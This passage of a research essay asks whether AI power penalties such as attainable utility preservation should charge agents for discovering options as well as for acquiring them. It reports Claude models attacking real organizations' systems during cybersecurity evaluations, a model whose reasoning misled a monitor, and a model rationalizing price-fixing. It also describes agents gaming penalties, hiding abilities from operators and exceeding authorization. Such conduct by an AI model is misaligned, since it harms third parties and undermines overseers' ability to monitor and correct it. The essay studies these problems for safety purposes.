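| Old | New | P(m₁, s₁) − P(m₀, s₀) | Yes |

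AUP uses the old model for both figures and takes s₀ to be the state that would have followed from doing nothing. An agent that unexpectedly sees the label while dusting the panel therefore receives no penalty. If AUP used the old model for s₀ and the new one for the state after dusting, the penalty would be 0.5.

Nayebi's belief-based version of AUP does change models, because the agent calculates the later score after seeing a human's reply. Suppose one of the auxiliary goals is for the off-switch to work, and the agent is 90 percent sure that it does. If the agent concludes from the reply that the switch has never worked, the expected score falls from 0.9 to 0. That goal then adds a change of 0.9 to the penalty's average, although the agent did nothing to the switch.

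In the experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agents kept a record of which situations they could reach from which others. The record started empty and the agents added routes as they found them, so their measured options grew during training. But the penalty used the same record for both the agent's actual position and the baseline, so the record's growth did not by itself increase the penalty.

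### A key and a lock

Suppose someone gives an agent a key that it couldn't have obtained by itself, and the agent also learns which lock the key fits. Either is useless without the other:

| Measured power | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know which lock | 1 | 1 |
| Knows which lock | 1 | 5 |

Power has risen by 4. In the formulas above, we change the model first. Learning about the lock without having the key adds nothing, and getting the key then adds 4, so all 4 units count as acquisition. But the arithmetic is equally correct if we change the state first. In that case, getting the key adds nothing, and learning about the lock then adds 4, so all 4 units count as discovery.

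This also means that there is more than one way to leave discovery out. With the old model for both figures, the penalized change is 1 − 1 = 0. With the new model for both, it is 5 − 1 = 4. The difference between these results measures how much the key and the knowledge depend on each other:

[P(m₁, s₁) − P(m₁, s₀)] − [P(m₀, s₁) − P(m₀, s₀)] = 4 − 0 = 4

If this quantity is zero, the order doesn't matter. That would be the case if the agent got a key to a door it already knew about and learned that its e-mail tool worked, as long as neither affected the other's value.

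The order of events can matter as well as the order of calculation. Suppose the designers penalize acquisitions as they happen, using whatever model the agent has at the time, and never penalize discoveries. An agent that learns about the lock on Monday and gets the key on Tuesday receives a penalty of 4. If it gets the key first, it receives no penalty, because the key looked useless at the time. An agent could exploit this by collecting unlabeled keys and finding out later what they open. The loophole is smaller for an agent that expects to find out, since its estimate of a key's value already includes what it expects to learn. The designers could close the loophole by recalculating the whole period with the new model, which would give a penalty of 4 for either order.

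### Averaging the two orders

Banks have a similar problem when they compare forecasts of credit losses. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe how analysts start with last year's forecast and replace one input at a time with this year's, recording how much the forecast changes at each step. These changes always add up to the total difference between the two forecasts, but the amount attributed to each input can depend on the order in which the inputs are replaced.

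One remedy is to average over every possible order. The result is called the Shapley value, after a method for dividing the gains of cooperation among the people who produced them. With only a model and a state to replace, there are two orders:

Acquisition = ½ · [P(m₁, s₁) − P(m₁, s₀)] + ½ · [P(m₀, s₁) − P(m₀, s₀)] = ½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2

Discovery = ½ · [P(m₁, s₀) − P(m₀, s₀)] + ½ · [P(m₁, s₁) − P(m₀, s₁)] = ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2

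*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists four conditions, and only this method meets all of them. The shares add up to the total, a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and factors that always contribute equally get equal shares. If the measure is the sum of two others, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Averaging divides the 4 units without favoring either order, but it doesn't determine whether the designers should penalize discovery. The split is even because the key and the knowledge are each useless alone, and the method requires that equal contributions get equal shares. Designers who suspect that knowledge should be treated differently from equipment have little reason to accept that requirement, so for them a penalty of 2 for the key is a compromise between 0 and 4.

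The average also depends on how finely the designers divide the factors. Suppose the agent has to learn where the door is as well as which lock the key fits, and that power stays at 1 unless the agent has the key and both facts. If the designers count three separate factors, each gets a third of the 4 units, so acquisition gets 1.33 and discovery gets 2.67. If they count the two facts as one factor, the split is 2 and 2 again. Mei and Lin advise choosing the groups before looking at the results.

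They also point out that every combination of old and new inputs has to make sense, and this can fail for an agent too. If engineers fit a robot with a new kind of arm, its old model may not predict what the arm does. In that case, P(m₀, s₁) is undefined until someone decides what to assume.

### Is stored information part of the model or the state?

The split assumes that we can separate an agent's model from the state of the world, but the agent's memory is physically part of the world. For example, reading a password from a note is a discovery if we count the agent's memory as part of the model, and an acquisition if we count it as part of the state.

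Researchers already use states that include information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) explains that a standard way to model an agent that can't see the full state of the world is to treat its beliefs as the state. The model then consists of fixed rules for how those beliefs change, so nothing the agent learns from observation counts as a discovery. A penalty that exempted discovery would therefore still penalize the agent for reading the label on the panel. Nayebi also puts some information in the state, namely the source code, weights or prompt of every sub-agent that the main agent has started. An agent that writes a password into a sub-agent's prompt therefore changes the state, even if merely remembering the password would not.

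Counting all stored information as part of the model causes the opposite problem. Downloading a program that cracks passwords would then count as a discovery. Nearly all of a software agent's equipment is information, so a rule that exempted everything in memory could exempt most of what such an agent might acquire.

A compromise is to ask what the information does for the agent. From a password, the agent learns which of its existing actions will succeed, while a cracking program does work the agent would otherwise have to do itself. This distinction matches most people's intuitions, but it isn't sharp. An agent that can write any text could, in the weakest sense of "could", have written the program itself. The download saves time, which might be ten minutes for one agent and ten years for another.

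Suppose the agent downloads a file that lists the door codes for a whole building but hasn't opened it yet. If the agent knows that the file contains door codes, most of the gain comes with the download, before it has learned any of the codes, because it can already plan to look one up. As with the label on the panel, the gain is large only if the chance to download the file was about to disappear, for instance because the server was going offline.

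When a robot gains a skill by practice, engineers could sometimes test which part of it has changed. If the robot that taught itself to cross uneven rocks has one network that predicts the effects of its movements and another that controls its motors, they could copy only the prediction network into an identical, untrained robot. If that robot then crosses the rocks, the gain was knowledge and belongs in the model. If it still falls over, at least part of the gain lies in the control network, which is natural to count as equipment. Engineers can't run this test when a single network does both jobs.

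### Bad news

An agent can also learn that an option never existed. In the example of the door with one button, the agent is 90 percent sure that the button works, and then reads that it has never worked. Its attainable utility falls from 0.9 to 0. The state hasn't changed, so the discovery part is −0.9.

A discovery that lowers an agent's measured power can offset an acquisition that raises it. If bad news lowers the measure by 0.9 at the same moment that someone gives the agent a new tool worth 0.9, the total change is zero, and a penalty on the total would not account for the tool. Designers can avoid this by splitting the change into discovery and acquisition before penalizing each part separately.

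They also have to decide how to treat decreases. A penalty can apply to any change, apply only to increases, or add increases and subtract decreases. Suppose the agent starts out 50 percent sure that the button works and then hears a series of conflicting reports. Its attainable utility is the probability that the button works.

| News | Attainable utility afterwards | Penalty on any change | Penalty on increases only | Penalty with refunds |
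|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague thinks the button works | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A notice reports a fault | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| A log says someone repaired it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The log was for another door | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| A technician confirms that it works | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **2.5** | **1.5** | **0.5** |

After the fourth report, the agent is back where it started. Its total penalty is 2 under the penalty on any change, 1 under the penalty on increases, and 0 under the penalty with refunds. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) states the general rule that when a quantity returns to its starting value, its total increases and total decreases are equal, and each is half of the total movement. Unless it gets refunds, an agent that receives enough contradictory reports can therefore accumulate an unlimited penalty without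 becoming any more powerful.

The choice also affects whether an agent has a reason to avoid learning about its own limits. Suppose the agent that is 90 percent sure the button works can read a notice that will settle the question. It expects a 0.9 chance that its measured power will rise by 0.1 and a 0.1 chance that it will fall by 0.9. Its expected penalty is 0.18 if any change counts and 0.09 if only increases count, so under either rule it has some reason not to read the notice. If falls reduce the penalty at the same rate that rises increase it, the expected penalty is zero.

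Refunds don't exempt every discovery, though. The label on the two-button panel raises attainable utility from 0.5 to 1 whichever button it names, so all three penalties equal 0.5. With refunds, an agent with consistent beliefs has an average penalty of zero for learning whether the button works, but it is still penalized for learning which button to press.

Refunds favor an agent that starts out overconfident. If it is certain that ten buttons work and then learns that six are dead, it gets a refund of 6 without ever having been charged for those options. The designers could prevent this by capping refunds at the amount the agent has already been charged. In the table, this cap would reduce the refund for the fault notice from 0.7 to 0.4 and raise the final total from 0.5 to 0.8.

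### When refunds cancel the whole penalty

Refunding acquisitions as well as discoveries can remove the penalty's effect on behavior altogether. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the relevant theorem in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They were studying extra rewards that help an agent learn, but the theorem also applies to penalties. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, slightly below 1, and let Pₜ be its measured power at step t. Suppose that at each step the agent pays:

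λ · (γPₜ₊₁ − Pₜ)

This is almost the same as charging for every increase and refunding every decrease. To find the total as the agent sees it, we multiply each later payment by another factor of γ. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that all the intermediate terms then cancel, which leaves, after T steps:

λ · (γᵀP_T − P₀)

If the agent runs forever and its power has an upper limit, the term γᵀP_T shrinks to zero. Only −λP₀ remains, and the agent can't affect its starting power. Its best plan is therefore the same as without a penalty, however large λ is.

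In the key example, let λ be 1 and γ be 0.99. An agent that stays at a power of 1 receives a bonus of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 1 after discounting. An agent that takes the key receives an immediate penalty of 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95, then a bonus of 0.05 at every later step while it keeps the key. If it never loses the key, those bonuses add up to 4.95 after discounting, so its net gain is also 1.

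The result would be the same if the power estimate changed as the agent learned from the states it visited, because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to quantities that depend on the whole history of those states.

When the agent's run ends, the theorem still holds if the quantity is zero in every final state, a condition that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Attainable utility meets this condition if the run ends in shutdown, which reduces every score to zero. Shutdown would then cancel any remaining penalty for the agent's power. If the run instead stops at a fixed time with the agent still on, the final term remains and depends on what the agent did, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out. The agent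 is then penalized only for the power it holds at the end, so it could use the key for most of the run and return it just before the deadline.

Removing the γ from the formula, so that the penalty is λ · (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ), restores some of the deterrent. Taking the key then reduces the agent's reward by 4 immediately, and the agent recovers none of this while it keeps the key. If it returns the key 100 steps later, discounting shrinks the recovered reward to about 1.5, so borrowing the key carries a net penalty of about 2.5.

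Designers could also limit refunds to corrections. An agent charged for gaining a key would get a refund on learning that the key had never fitted any lock, but not for returning a key that worked. This keeps the full charge for real acquisitions, but gives the agent no reward for handing back power it no longer needs.

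## Reasons for and against charging for discovery

Designers who can separate discovery from acquisition, even roughly, still have to decide whether to penalize the agent for discovery. Hardly anyone has argued this question directly, but many of the premises on both sides can be found in writing about why agents might seek power.

### Knowing how to do harm

One argument for penalizing discovery is that the penalty is meant to keep an agent from becoming able to do serious harm on purpose. To do a particular harm on purpose, an agent has to know which actions would cause it, or at least how to find out. A discovery can supply that knowledge, just as an acquisition can supply a missing tool. If designers penalize acquiring the tool because it makes the agent more dangerous, they have the same reason to penalize gaining the knowledge.

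Suppose the keypad protects a vault, and there is a 1 percent chance that the agent would rob the vault if it knew how. If the agent has one attempt and doesn't know the code, the chance of a robbery is 1 percent of 1 in 10,000, or one in a million. Reading the slip of paper raises the chance to 1 in 100, a ten-thousandfold increase that few pieces of equipment would match.

But agents also do harm by accident, and knowledge helps to prevent accidents. Suppose an agent has to open one of two valves, one of which waters some plants while the other floods an archive. If the valves have no labels, the agent floods the archive half the time, whatever its intentions, but if they have labels, it floods the archive only when it means to. Reading the labels therefore changes the risk of a flood from ½ to q, the probability that the agent is hostile, which lowers the risk if q is below ½. Learning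 the vault code has no such benefit, because a well-meaning agent would leave the vault alone anyway.

The argument is therefore convincing for discoveries like the vault code, which allow a harm that would almost never happen by chance. It is much weaker for discoveries about what the agent's ordinary actions do, and those are probably far more common in everyday work.

### Information as a means to almost any goal

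Designers penalize power because it helps with most goals, and information helps with most goals too. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro expects such systems to gather information as well, by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. They would also look for more efficient ways to use what they already have, since finding an improvement takes effort only once and the benefit lasts. To improve themselves, they would need a precise model of their own design, and building one would involve learning about their own options.

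Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, likewise expects agents with many different goals to value many kinds of information. The usual measure of that value is the expected result of the best decision with the information minus that of the best decision without it. Under standard assumptions, the difference is never negative.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* generalizes the claim. It defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and others. If an agent's goals are drawn at random, without favoring any outcome, the agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can always ignore the information.

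At the panel, an agent that hasn't read the label can give the door any chance of opening between 0 and ½, while reading the label first extends that range to between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent must decide whether to read the label before the technician seals the panel, and its goal is equally likely to be an open door or a closed one. If it wants the door open, it will read the label. If it wants the door closed, it can leave the buttons alone without reading the label, so it might as well decide by tossing a coin. The agent therefore has a 75 percent chance of reading the label.

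If designers penalize an agent for acquiring keys and computers but not information, the agent can avoid the penalty by seeking information instead. Suppose getting into a storeroom is worth 0.3 to an agent, which can either buy a key or search for the door code. Either would raise its average attainable utility by 0.5, and the penalty weight λ is 1. Buying the key leaves the agent with 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while searching for the code leaves it with the full 0.3, so it searches for the code and gets in despite the penalty on keys.

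Designers also cannot count on penalizing the agent later, since AUP penalizes it very little for using an option it already knows about, unless doing so damages its ability to pursue other goals. If an option will still be available tomorrow, the search for it may be the only stage at which a penalty could deter the agent.

However, agents may not seek everything that would be useful to them. Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with most goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent usually has several goals and won't pursue one no matter how much that harms the others. Thorstad could use money for many things but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, most employees could find some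 use for a colleague's password but never go looking for it.

Thorstad's evidence about AI is weaker. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give people tumors to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in conversation does not reliably predict what it will do during a task. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Thorstad's objection also applies equally to money, computers and information, so anyone persuaded by it has less reason to penalize power at all, and no special reason to exempt discovery.

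A better reply is that information is not always worth having. Bostrom notes that it is worthless if it will never affect a decision, and that agents may prefer to do without it if it is expensive to collect or if they can ask a reliable expert. An extreme case from biology is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. With the panel, even a small cost stops agents that want the door closed from reading the label, so the share that reads it falls from 75 percent to at most 50. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concedes that information is almost never free.

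Discovery also leads only to options the agent already has. An agent that is penalized for every acquisition but not for discoveries can freely learn to use everything within its reach, but it can't extend its reach without penalty. How much this limit matters depends on where designers have put the agent. Exempting discovery leaves little unpenalized in a sealed test environment with three tools, but it could leave nearly everything unpenalized for an agent that has an open internet connection and can write any program.

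### Secrets and resources

If designers exempt discovery and charge for resources, they need to tell the two apart, but information can behave much like a resource. People buy, steal, store and lend it, and a secret such as a stock tip can lose its value when others learn it. If every way of drawing the line exempts some resources, a capable agent will look for those and collect them. On this argument, designers should charge for both.

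Writers disagree about where to draw the line between gaining information and gaining resources. Omohundro discusses gathering information under resource acquisition. Bostrom groups it with intelligence, under cognitive enhancement, and treats resources separately. Azarm and colleagues count unnecessary data collection as acquiring resources. Bostrom also observes that the value of resources depends on the available technology, so new knowledge can turn something worthless into a resource without physically changing it.

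Conversely, an agent can need resources in order to know more. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

A distinction can be useful even without a sharp boundary. Towns set speed limits although no exact speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving. Reading the label on the panel is clearly a discovery, and taking over a data center is clearly an acquisition, so a rule could treat them differently even if it handled downloaded software badly. This defense is weaker for an agent than for a town, because an agent that maximizes its score has a reason to seek out the cases the rule handles badly. The argument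 is therefore a reason not to exempt everything that takes the form of information, but only a weak reason not to exempt what an agent learns by looking at its surroundings.

Much of what seems wrong with taking a secret also lies in how the agent gets it, rather than in the discovery itself. Suppose one agent learns a door code from a notice on the wall and another learns it by opening a colleague's mail. A charge on discovery would treat them alike, because both learned the same thing. Designers who object to opening the mail could penalize that directly, whatever the agent finds. Omohundro's examples fit this distinction. He lists manipulation and theft among the harmful ways to get resources, but counts finding new ways to use existing resources, such as solar energy, as a benefit.

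### The option was there all along

The main argument against charging is that a discovery changes nothing for which the penalty should apply. It has three premises:

- A power penalty should apply to changes in an agent's power.
- An agent's power consists of what it could bring about from its current situation.
- A discovery leaves what the agent could bring about unchanged.

Any rise in measured power after a discovery therefore corrects a mistake in the earlier measurement. A landowner who learns from a new survey that a field is two acres larger than recorded in the deed hasn't acquired two acres. Similarly, the office agent could send e-mail outside the company before it read its configuration file, so whoever estimated its power at zero was wrong.

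The argument works only if "could" means the same thing in its last two premises. If it means only that some available action would work, whether or not the agent knows which one, a discovery leaves the agent's abilities unchanged, but by that definition a thief gains no power by stealing a password either. If "could" also requires knowing which action to take, a discovery changes what the agent could do, and the last premise is false.

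The earlier measurement wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. Before reading the label, an agent with one press has a one-half chance of opening the door under any plan that doesn't involve reading it. That figure is correct, and more careful reasoning from the same evidence wouldn't have improved it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats new information as a chance event in the agent's future, so it counts the lotteries the agent can choose given what it will know at the time. On that definition, an agent that passes up the chance to read the label ends up with less power than one that reads it, though the buttons work the same way for both.

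Correcting an estimate of an agent's power may still call for a response, even when the earlier figure was plainly wrong. Suppose designers want an agent to hold no more than 3 units of power and believe it holds 2, then learn that it has held 5 from the start. Penalizing it for gaining 3 units would misdescribe what happened, but the agent is still over the limit, and the designers would presumably want to do something about that. So the argument is strong against a penalty on changes in power but has little force against a limit on total power.

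### What a charge on learning would discourage

An agent that loses reward by learning will learn less. Let v be the amount by which some information is expected to raise the agent's task reward, and let w be the average amount by which it would raise attainable utility for the auxiliary goals. If the agent foresees both and is charged for the second, it should seek the information only when:

v > λ · w

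When information helps equally with the task and the auxiliary goals, any penalty weight λ above 1 makes learning it a net loss. The usual result that information never has negative value no longer applies because, as Bostrom explains, it assumes that knowledge matters only through the decisions it improves, and a penalty on discovery counts against knowledge itself.

Penalizing discovery could weaken the penalty on acquiring power, as well as hinder the agent's work. An agent that doesn't know what a key opens will underestimate the penalty for taking it. The agent would also have some reason to stay ignorant.

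The same incentive can affect what the agent reports. If a company fined employees for mentioning that their key cards opened too many doors, they would soon stop reporting faulty cards. An agent that expects a charge whenever its operators find out about an unused ability has a similar reason not to report it. AUP may already penalize reports. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner expects AUP agents to take great care not to change the chance that people shut them down, and hopes that this will make them seek approval. Turner adds that an agent would allow small harmful effects only when it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

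Defenders of a charge can answer that it is meant to discourage some learning, such as searching a desk for door codes. They can add that AUP's charge for learning something is tiny if the agent could learn it just as well on the next step, so it would not deter ordinary curiosity. Designers can also choose λ so that information with a clear use in the task is still worth getting.

These answers are reasonable for exploration, where designers can weigh what they lose against what they prevent, but they don't work for disclosure. When an agent finds an ability that its operators overlooked, its report may be the only way for them to learn of it, and deterring that report has no safety benefit. A charge could avoid this problem only if it applied whether or not the agent reported the discovery, which would require another way to detect what the agent had learned.

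### Work that consists of finding things out

Almost any useful task requires an agent to learn something, and what it learns often has other uses. An agent that has to repair a failed backup will read the configuration files, and one of them may contain the password to the storage server. If designers can't charge for the irrelevant part of what an agent learns without charging for the rest, any charge high enough to deter irrelevant learning will also make the agent useless.

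Small charges can add up to more than a task's reward. Suppose the repair requires reading 200 files, each of which raises the agent's average attainable utility by 0.002. If designers charge for every rise and λ is 5, the total charge is 200 × 0.002 × 5 = 2. If the repair earns a reward of 1, the agent does better by leaving the backup broken.

Useful work also requires acquisitions, though, and nobody takes this as proof that acquisitions should go unpenalized. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) acknowledges that penalizing increases in ability looks confusing at first, since designers don't mind if an agent gets better at the right goal. Its method penalizes such improvements anyway, to stop agents from avoiding shutdown. Designers could penalize useful discoveries too if they thought the danger was comparable.

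They could also compare what the agent learns with what its task requires. Azarm and colleagues do something similar with resources and permissions. They define the minimum each task needs and treat only the excess as power-seeking, so a model isn't marked down for obtaining extra permissions that its task requires. Although they chose tasks for which a harmless approach was sufficient, their automated judges tended to flag too many actions as power-seeking. The researchers had to revise the judges' instructions several times and use human annotations to correct the final estimates. They note that the judges were often as unsure as the models about what a task required.

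The difficulty would be greater in research or debugging, where nobody can say beforehand which information will matter. By this argument, a uniform charge on discovery seems like a bad idea, and a more selective charge would be hard to apply. The argument doesn't rule out charging for discoveries that are plainly unrelated to the task.

### Charging for what the agent couldn't foresee

A penalty deters an agent from an action only if the agent can connect the action with the penalty. An agent that has never thought of an option can't predict that it will discover that option. If designers impose the penalty after the discovery, it comes too late to affect the choice that led to the discovery, so it punishes the agent for luck without making anyone safer.

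In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner describes the underlying problem with a phrase from psychology, "what you see is all there is". People tend to decide as though the facts in front of them were the only relevant ones, and neglect possibilities they haven't considered. Turner suggests that simple reward-maximizing agents share this fault. An agent with a penalty would too, since it can only be penalized in advance for possibilities in its model.

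This is right about an agent that plans each action from a fixed model. But an agent that learns by trial and error can learn from being charged for a discovery it didn't foresee. Suppose one panel in ten has a label, and designers charge the agent 0.5 each time it finds one. After the agent has turned over a few hundred panels, the charges will average about 0.05 per panel, and training will have made it correspondingly less inclined to turn them over. AUP charges the same amount per panel to an agent that knows from the start that there is a 10 percent chance of a label.

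Charging an agent after it discovers an option can work by making it wary of whole classes of action, such as turning things over, opening files or testing unfamiliar tools. Designers who use this method to get around the agent's unawareness of its options therefore accept the drawbacks of discouraging exploration. The method also can't prevent the first discovery, which could be enough to cause harm if the option is dangerous.

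### Acting on a wrong picture of the world

The arguments for and against charging for discovery depend partly on whether a latent option matters before the agent discovers it. If the option is harmless until then, the discovery creates the danger, and a charge on discovery at least targets the right event. But if an agent can do serious harm with an option it has misunderstood, designers need to deal with the option itself, and a charge applied only once the agent understands the option may come too late.

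Turner guessed in 2018 that an agent with a terrible model would be unlikely to have a large impact unless someone initially placed it near the means to do so. *Towards a New Impact Measure* also predicts that AUP will be less reliable in less intelligent agents, which may not understand how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are an unplanned test of this guess. In security exercises, Claude models were told they were in a simulation and had to break into a practice target, but a misconfigured internet connection let them enter other organizations' real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July.

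Anthropic's first explanation was that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation as too simple. It now thinks that the models reasoned in a biased way, disregarding evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. It examined three of the models in detail:

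- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But when the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of the model, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Making the evidence of reality stronger hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until the researchers made it unmistakable, at which point the model stopped.
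- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was working on a complete replica. When it eventually realized its mistake, it stopped at once. This may have been lucky, since the model carried on in most of the reruns.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.

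The research model is the clearest example of an agent using an option under a wrong description. It knew that it could enter the systems in front of it and knew how. For most of the run it apparently didn't know that they were real, but its actions still had real consequences. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because its stated beliefs may not have matched what it had effectively worked out. Opus 4.7 was wrong about its permission rather than its abilities.

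None of this refutes Turner's guess as worded, because the models' understanding of the world wasn't terrible. They were highly skilled, but mistaken or evasive about one or two important facts. They were also close to the means of doing harm, with a live connection and without the security safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. But the guess offers little reassurance about capable agents. An agent can understand almost everything about its situation and still cause serious harm through one error, if its operators have made the same error and left the means available.

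In these incidents, however, the option was only partly latent. The models found the connection and used it deliberately, but they didn't know, or refused to accept, that the systems at the far end were real. In the cases Anthropic studied, telling the models this or giving them clear signs that the attack was unauthorized tended to make them safer. This supports the objection that charging for learning would discourage an agent from forming an accurate model of the world, at least for facts about what its actions affect.

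The incidents also bear on disclosure. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. But when it questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. And one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behavior, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A charge that relied on an agent's own account of what it had learned could fail in the same way.

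The models were not under a power penalty, so the incidents provide no evidence about whether one would have restrained them. The definitions suggest that this would depend on the auxiliary goals. Suppose an AUP agent has one chance to enter a real system but thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it is simulated, and one of its auxiliary goals requires control of a real system. Entering would raise its predicted score for that goal by only 0.05, so the penalty would be a twentieth of what it should be. Turner's 2018 version instead defines auxiliary goals by what the agent does and observes. If the agent expected the same observations from a simulated system as from a real one, its mistake wouldn't reduce the penalty.

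We also can't tell from the incidents how often such things happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but most of the transcripts came from other kinds of test. When it recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in one exercise, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far those figures apply outside the simulation. But it believes the original incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet, a remedy that works whether or not an agent knows what it could do.

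### What power means and what a charge does

The argument that the option was there all along concerns the meaning of "power", and it depends on the weak sense of "could". Part of the argument about secrets also concerns the meaning of "power", because it turns on whether learning a secret counts as acquiring something. The arguments about free routes to power, discouraged learning, useful work and unforeseen discoveries concern how a charge would affect an agent's behavior. The argument from deliberate harm involves both meaning and behavior, since it works only if "power" includes knowing how and a charge prevents more harm than it causes.

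Whether an agent has gained power and whether its designers should penalize what it did are separate questions. An agent that learns that its target is a real company's system gains power in the sense that requires knowledge, because it can now choose to attack a real company. Yet its designers should want it to make this discovery above all others. An agent that tries a thousand stolen passwords and finds that none of them works has gained no power in any sense, but its designers would still have good reason to penalize the attempt.

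## Rules that charge for some discoveries

Designers have at least four choices between charging an agent for everything it learns and charging it for nothing. They could charge only for information the task doesn't need, restrict the use of new options, count options before the agent finds them, or have the agent report what it finds.

### Charging for what the task didn't need

Azarm and colleagues treat only resources and permissions beyond a task's minimum as power-seeking. Designers could extend that standard to information. An overseer, meaning a person or separate program that checks the agent, would first find out what an ordinary way of doing the task reveals, perhaps by watching several people do it. After the agent's run, the overseer would calculate:

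Charge = λ · max(A_agent − A_ordinary, 0)

A_agent is the average attainable utility for the auxiliary goals given everything the agent has learned. A_ordinary is the same average given only what an ordinary run reveals. Both use the same state of the world, so new equipment doesn't affect the difference between them.

In the example of the failed backup, the rule that penalized every rise in average attainable utility gave the necessary files a penalty larger than the repair's reward of 1. This rule doesn't penalize those files. If the agent also opened a store of passwords that raised its average attainable utility by 0.3, with λ again at 5, the penalty would be 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the agent does better to finish the repair and leave the passwords alone.

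Whether such a rule penalizes a discovery depends on which run the overseer treats as ordinary. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, modified a simulated shop website so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could do their work. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o without memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed to log in. An overseer that used the weaker agents' runs as its standard would have penalized the successful agent for finding a password its task required. In research and debugging, there may be no ordinary run to use as a standard.

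The formula also charges an agent that comes across a door code by accident. To charge only for information the agent went looking for, the overseer would have to know what the agent expected to find. The overseer could learn that only from the agent's own predictions or reasoning.

### Free discovery, restricted use

Under another rule, the agent can learn anything, but it can't use a newly found option until the overseer approves it. A permission system checks each action against a list when the agent tries to take it, and nobody calculates a charge. The system has to be separate from the agent, because an agent that misjudges its situation may see no reason to ask for approval. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, for example, a model assumed it had permission to attack.

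The list can name either what the agent may do or what it may not do. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies this choice in an economic model. In one application, a purchasing manager knows of products that the organization has never heard of. If the organization lists only forbidden products, the manager can buy anything it has overlooked and has no reason to mention those products. If it lists permitted products, the manager has to reveal a product to get it approved.

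Even then, the manager may gain by revealing only some of the products. Suppose products range in price from 0 to 1, and the manager's ideal product for a job is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The organization always prefers a product 0.1 cheaper than the manager's ideal, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. By Auster and Pavoni's formulas, an organization that knew every product would permit prices up to 0.8. A manager who hides the products between about 0.72 and 0.88 can get the one at 0.88 approved, because the organization must then choose between a limit of 0.72, which is rather low, and one of 0.88, which is rather high. If the organization already knows about the product at 0.8, hiding products no longer helps the manager.

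The same economists surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors, and the results fit this prediction, though they rely on the investors' own reports. Less knowledgeable investors said they were offered fewer products and perceived those products as more extreme. An AI agent that helped write its own list of permissions could influence the result in the same way if it had its own preferences about what to get approved.

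Auster and Pavoni also consider letting the manager propose new products later, once the details of a job are known. They give conditions under which this always benefits the organization, provided the manager's initial disclosure stays the same. But it gives the manager a reason to hold products back at the start. The organization learns less from each proposal than a fully informed one would, because it can't ask why the manager didn't propose something else.

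It can be hard to say which of an AI agent's actions are new. Typing four digits on a keypad is the same kind of action whether or not they open the door, so a list that permits typing digits also permits using the code. The permission system therefore has to account for what an action will achieve. One way to do this, offered by Song and colleagues, is to estimate how strongly each action influences later states. When agents typed a valid password, the average estimate was 0.154 bits, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. The negative average is a result of the approximation, since the true quantity can't be negative on average. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant.

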